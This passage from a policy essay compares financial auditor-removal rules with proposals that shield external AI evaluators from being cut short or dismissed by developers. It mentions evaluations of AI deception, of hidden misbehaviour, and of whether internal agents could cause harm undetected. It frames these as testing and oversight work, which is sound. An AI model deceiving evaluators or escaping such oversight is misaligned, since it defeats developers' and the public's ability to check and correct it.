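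## Rules that make an evaluator hard to remove

A legal duty to hire an auditor doesn't oblige a company to keep the same one. Under the Illinois law, for example, a company could replace an auditor that asked awkward questions with a more agreeable firm the next year. In financial auditing, British and American rules have addressed this problem for decades by letting a company dismiss its auditor but making it hard to do so quietly.

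### How a British company dismisses its auditor

Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can dismiss an auditor at any time by a simple majority vote. The directors can't do it on their own. The procedure has several steps:

1. Whoever proposes the dismissal gives the company 28 days' notice, and the company immediately sends the auditor a copy.
2. The auditor may write a reply, which the company has to send to every shareholder. If the reply doesn't reach them in time, the auditor can have it read out at the meeting.
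3. The shareholders vote. If they dismiss the auditor, the company has 14 days to notify Companies House, the public register.
4. The departing auditor sends the company a statement of its reasons. Auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers always have to do this, while auditors of other companies can skip it if they leave at the normal end of their term or for certain harmless reasons.
5. If the auditor thinks shareholders or creditors need to know something in the statement, the company has 14 days to send it to them or ask a court to stop it. The court can do so if the auditor is seeking needless publicity for defamatory material.
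6. Unless the company goes to court, the auditor also files the statement at Companies House, where anyone can read it.

An auditor that resigns with such a statement can make the directors call a shareholders' meeting to hear its explanation. The Act also treats removing an auditor over a disagreement about accounting or audit methods as unfair to shareholders, so a shareholder can ask a court for a remedy.

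The number of dismissals these rules have prevented is hard to know, because directors who consider dismissing an auditor and decide against it leave no record. The rules do little about an auditor that leaves without complaint. A firm that has lost an argument with a client may prefer a bland statement to a public fight, particularly if it hopes to win work from similar companies.

The rules also make no difference when nobody wants to remove the auditor. They can help an auditor who has found a problem, but they don't make a complacent one look harder. KPMG audited the construction company Carillion for 19 years and never qualified its opinion before the company collapsed in January 2018. Britain's accounting regulator later fined KPMG £21 million for its failures.

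Rules that protect an auditor from removal depend on the company having one. If a British public company fails to appoint an auditor, the government can appoint one. The closest equivalent in AI is the European Commission's power to send in its own experts.

### What an American company has to report

A company listed in the United States has four business days to report a change of auditor to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. The report is public and covers:

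- whether the company dismissed the auditor or the auditor chose to leave
- whether the auditor's reports for the past two years contained an adverse or qualified opinion
- whether the board or its audit committee approved the change
- any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the two sides had not resolved it
- certain warnings from the auditor, for example that it could no longer rely on what managers told it

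The company gives the former auditor a copy of its disclosure and asks for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it. The company files that letter too, normally within ten business days. If the company had already consulted the new auditor about a disputed question, it must also disclose that, which makes opinion shopping easier to see.

These reports can have a large effect on investors. In October 2024, Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers. Super Micro's Form 8-K disclosed that Ernst & Young was no longer willing to rely on representations from the company's management and audit committee, and the shares fell by about a third that day. A special committee of the board later reported finding no evidence of misconduct, and the company filed its overdue accounts without restating earlier years.

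The American rules have a large gap, because a company doesn't have to say why it dismissed its auditor. In 2008 an advisory committee to the US Treasury recommended closing it. The rules have not ended opinion shopping either. Lennox found signs of it among American companies between 1996 and 1998, when they already had to report changes of auditor.

A company can also have an individual removed without changing audit firms. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Arthur Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's practices. In 2001 the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. Enron kept Andersen as its auditor, so it had no change to report. A similar reporting rule for AI would need to cover individual evaluators as well as firms.

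The American timetable suits AI better than the British one. Britain's 28 days' notice is longer than most pre-release evaluations, while a report due within four business days, as in the United States, could still appear before a launch. But the British statement of reasons is worth copying because it lets the auditor give its own account instead of only commenting on the company's.

### The evaluators' letter and the AEF-1 standard

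On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge, evaluators and academics set out their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff of Transluce and SecureBio. They called on every frontier company to embed evaluators from several organisations, under conditions that would make removal harder:

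- Evaluators keep full editorial control. Companies can ask for redactions only within a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' data.
- Evaluators get the access of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings or reasonable methods, including through lawsuits, and evaluators' funding survives such findings.
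- Evaluators aren't owned or governed by frontier companies, have no other significant business with them, and take no payment that depends on the result.
- Evaluators can speak promptly and without filtering to the company's board.

The last condition resembles the role of an audit committee. If a product team cuts a test short to protect a launch date, the evaluator can tell the directors, who may not have known.

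The signatories also want evaluators to be open about their access and terms, so a published report would show if a company had narrowed the work. But the letter does not separately require anyone to tell the public if a company halts an evaluation and no report appears. It also does not specify who would decide whether a company had retaliated. The signatories acknowledge that their list is incomplete and want such conditions codified and enforced.

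They point to AEF-1 as a start. This voluntary standard, the source of the 20-business-day figure, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several loopholes. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left one or are discussing a job there. One evaluator on METR's November study of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist entry was still "No". METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself, even though the question didn't cover them. This loophole would be easy to close. The journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests over the previous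 48 months.

AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar that company's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue its work. The announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

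Bak-Coleman's hardest objection to answer is that AEF-1 can't address the leverage that future access gives developers over current evaluations. Readers can learn from a checklist that an evaluator hopes to return, but the developer still decides whether it does. Better disclosure might make readers more cautious without making the evaluator more willing to report unwelcome findings.

### Assessments that don't wait for a launch

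An evaluator loses less from a shortened pre-release test if it also has access at other times. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess each company as a whole periodically, rather than a single model, and to combine the assessments into reports on the industry. Launch dates would matter less, because an evaluator could return to a question it had no time to answer before a release.

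METR's proposal of October 2026 fills in what such an assessment needs. METR wants to examine three subjects:

- Alignment: what a developer's internal incidents show, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour.
- Control: whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- Acceleration: how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

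For experiments on unreleased models, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR qualified this request with "ideally", and its agreement with OpenAI the next month was narrower.

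Apollo Research asks for similar access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator confined to the final checkpoint can therefore miss a serious problem even if the developer keeps every promise about time and access. Ongoing access would address this, but it would also give the developer more access to revoke.

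The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would show readers how much an auditor could check. At the lowest of the four levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor uses more non-public information and examines risks across the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible.

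If a developer withheld records halfway through an audit, the auditor could give its conclusions a lower level. Readers would notice only if the developer had already announced which level it was aiming for. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and freedom for auditors to adjust their scope as problems emerge. That freedom would have helped the Hugging Face investigators, whose agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions.

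AVERI, the institute Brundage runs, has since tried one way of giving auditors deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### Pooled money and safe harbours

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that small evaluators depend too much on the companies they assess, and proposes a pooled AI Assessment Fund. An evaluator paid from a pool doesn't lose its income when one developer is angry with it. This protects evaluators only if developers can't reduce their contributions after a bad report or decide which evaluator gets the money. Otherwise, they could punish an evaluator through the fund almost as easily as through a contract.

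Paying evaluators from a central pool would help commercial testers most. It would do little for METR, which needs access more than fees. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that central payment works on its own.

Researchers who test a model without the developer's invitation need a different kind of protection. Companies' rules against misuse often also forbid testing whether misuse is possible. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will help with a crime may look much like a criminal asking for help. In March 2024 more than 200 people signed a letter asking companies for a "safe harbor", according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

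01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* explains that companies can enforce these rules by suspending accounts, often with no formal way to appeal, or by suing. The signatories wanted legal and technical protection for good-faith research. Such protection applies to models already public, so it can't replace a pre-release test, but it could let an outsider check a developer's claims soon after launch without asking permission.

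Progress has been slow. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where speakers were still calling for the same protections. That month US officials declined to exempt this kind of research from a copyright law on bypassing digital locks, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from the platforms' own rules. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended safe harbours limited to people who follow established good practice, and the September letter included another request for protection from retaliatory lawsuits. These protections have plenty of support, but the repeated requests suggest that researchers still can't rely on them.

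### Which removals each proposal addresses

The table shows how the financial rules would apply if lawmakers had copied them for AI evaluations. None of the AI proposals is binding on its own.

| Proposal | Refusal | Delay | Narrowed scope | Restricted publication | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British departure rules | No help without a duty to appoint | No help | No help unless the evaluator leaves | Departing evaluator can publish its reasons | Early dismissal needs a vote, with a right of reply |
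| US Form 8-K rules | No help without a duty to appoint | No help | Serious disagreements over scope become public if the evaluator leaves | Evaluator can publicly contradict the company | Public notice within four business days |
| September 2026 letter | Asks all frontier companies to embed evaluators | Continuing presence reduces dependence on launch dates | Access like that of senior risk staff | Full editorial control, limited redactions | Protection from retaliation, but no public notice |
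| AEF-1 | No help | Treats 20 business days as often necessary | Checklist can show weak access | Reveals conflicts and terms | No help if no report appears |
| METR's October proposal | Depends on the developer's consent | Assessment need not wait for a launch | Asks for access comparable to an employee's | Aims to give the public evidence | No specific protection |
| AI Assurance Levels | No help | Conclusions expire when conditions change | Lower level reveals weaker checks | Standard reports, with full versions for boards | No specific protection |
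| Pooled fund | No help | No help | No help | Removes the fear of losing a fee | Evaluator keeps its income |
| Safe harbour | Outsiders can test without an invitation | Testing starts only after release | Researchers choose their own questions | Less risk of a lawsuit | Protects accounts from suspension |

Narrowed evaluations and restricted publication get the most attention, probably because these proposals come from people who already work with developers and know those problems best. Refusal to admit an evaluator gets the least attention, and only a legal duty to admit one would address it directly before release.

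### What a notice of removal would contain

A notice like Form 8-K would be easy to add to any of these proposals. Suppose a developer agrees to a 20-day evaluation of a new model, then moves the launch earlier and cuts back the evaluation.

| Fact | Entry in the notice |
|---|---|
| Agreed terms | 20 business days; final checkpoint with and without safeguards; the model's written reasoning; tests for hacking, biology and deception |
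| Actual terms | 9 business days; the same checkpoint; no written reasoning; tests for hacking and biology only |
| Who changed them, and when | The developer, on the sixth business day |
| Developer's reason | Earlier launch; worry that the reasoning could reveal training methods |
| Earlier warnings | The evaluator raised a serious concern about deception on the fourth day, and the two sides had not resolved it |
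| Approval | The head of product approved the change; the board's safety committee learned of it afterwards |
| Replacement | No other evaluator took over the dropped work |
| Evaluator's reply | Agrees with the dates; disputes that an earlier launch required withholding the reasoning |

Without the notice, the system card could truthfully state that an outside evaluator had tested the model for hacking and biological risks. Readers wouldn't know that the evaluator had also meant to test for deception, or that it had raised a concern two days before the developer dropped that test. Knowing the order of events would give directors, regulators and journalists a specific question to ask. It doesn't prove that the developer was hiding something, since the developer may have moved the launch because of a competitor.

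The notice also changes how much confidence a clean report justifies. In the earlier example, a clean report after a full test left a 4.3% chance of a severe flaw. If the shortened test detects only 25% of flaws instead of 60%, the chance is 7.7%. If developers are also twice as likely to cut short the evaluation of a flawed model, it rises to about 14%. A reader who didn't know the test had been shortened would still put the chance at 4.3%.

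Parts of such a notice already exist. In its November study of Anthropic, METR listed which key evidence it could and could not discuss after the redactions, according to a German version published in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Apollo can give similar explanations at OpenAI. But as reported, neither arrangement requires the developer to announce that it has cut or ended the evaluator's work.

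The developer should publish a notice within a few days of the change and no later than the model's release. If the notice would reveal an unreleased model, the developer could file it privately with a regulator and publish it at release. The notice should also have a final publication date, so that a developer can't keep it secret forever by never releasing the model.

### Objections to stronger protection

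Developers can object that even a short notice may leak secrets. This worry has some basis, since METR treats the mere existence of its access to an unreleased model as confidential. But the notice in the example contains dates, types of access and broad subjects, not the model's reasoning or the evaluator's results. If a developer thought one entry too revealing, it could replace it with a general description and let the evaluator dispute the change. METR found that it couldn't clearly describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing sensitive information, so a few gaps would remain.

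An evaluator that was nearly impossible to remove could also gain too much power. It might work slowly, keep widening its questions or threaten a damaging statement just before a share offering. The field is also small and closely connected. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the forum behind the letter has twelve member organisations, many of them part of a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Shared backgrounds are a reason not to give a few groups a permanent right of entry, though they don't make the groups' findings wrong.

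Under these rules, an AI developer could still remove an evaluator that leaked secrets or ran unsafe tests, just as British shareholders can dismiss an auditor whenever a majority wants to. Anthropic could still have stopped its outside cyber evaluations on the day it began investigating the incidents, then explained the halt within four business days. An accreditation body, like the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, could deal with evaluators that abused their position. Fixed terms would stop any single group from becoming a permanent gatekeeper.

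Developers who find the terms too strict may invite no evaluators at all. This is a serious problem for voluntary schemes, because every new right for evaluators gives developers less reason to invite them. Investigators from METR and Redwood had this worry when writing about the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators could agree to reject contracts without basic protections, but a developer might then hire a more compliant firm, and the agreement might also raise questions under competition law.

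A notice requirement can reduce this problem if it applies to the release of a model instead of the contract with an evaluator. Every developer would then have to state which outsiders it had invited, which it had refused access when they asked, and what had changed after work began. A developer could not avoid the requirement by inviting nobody, because it would have to report that too.
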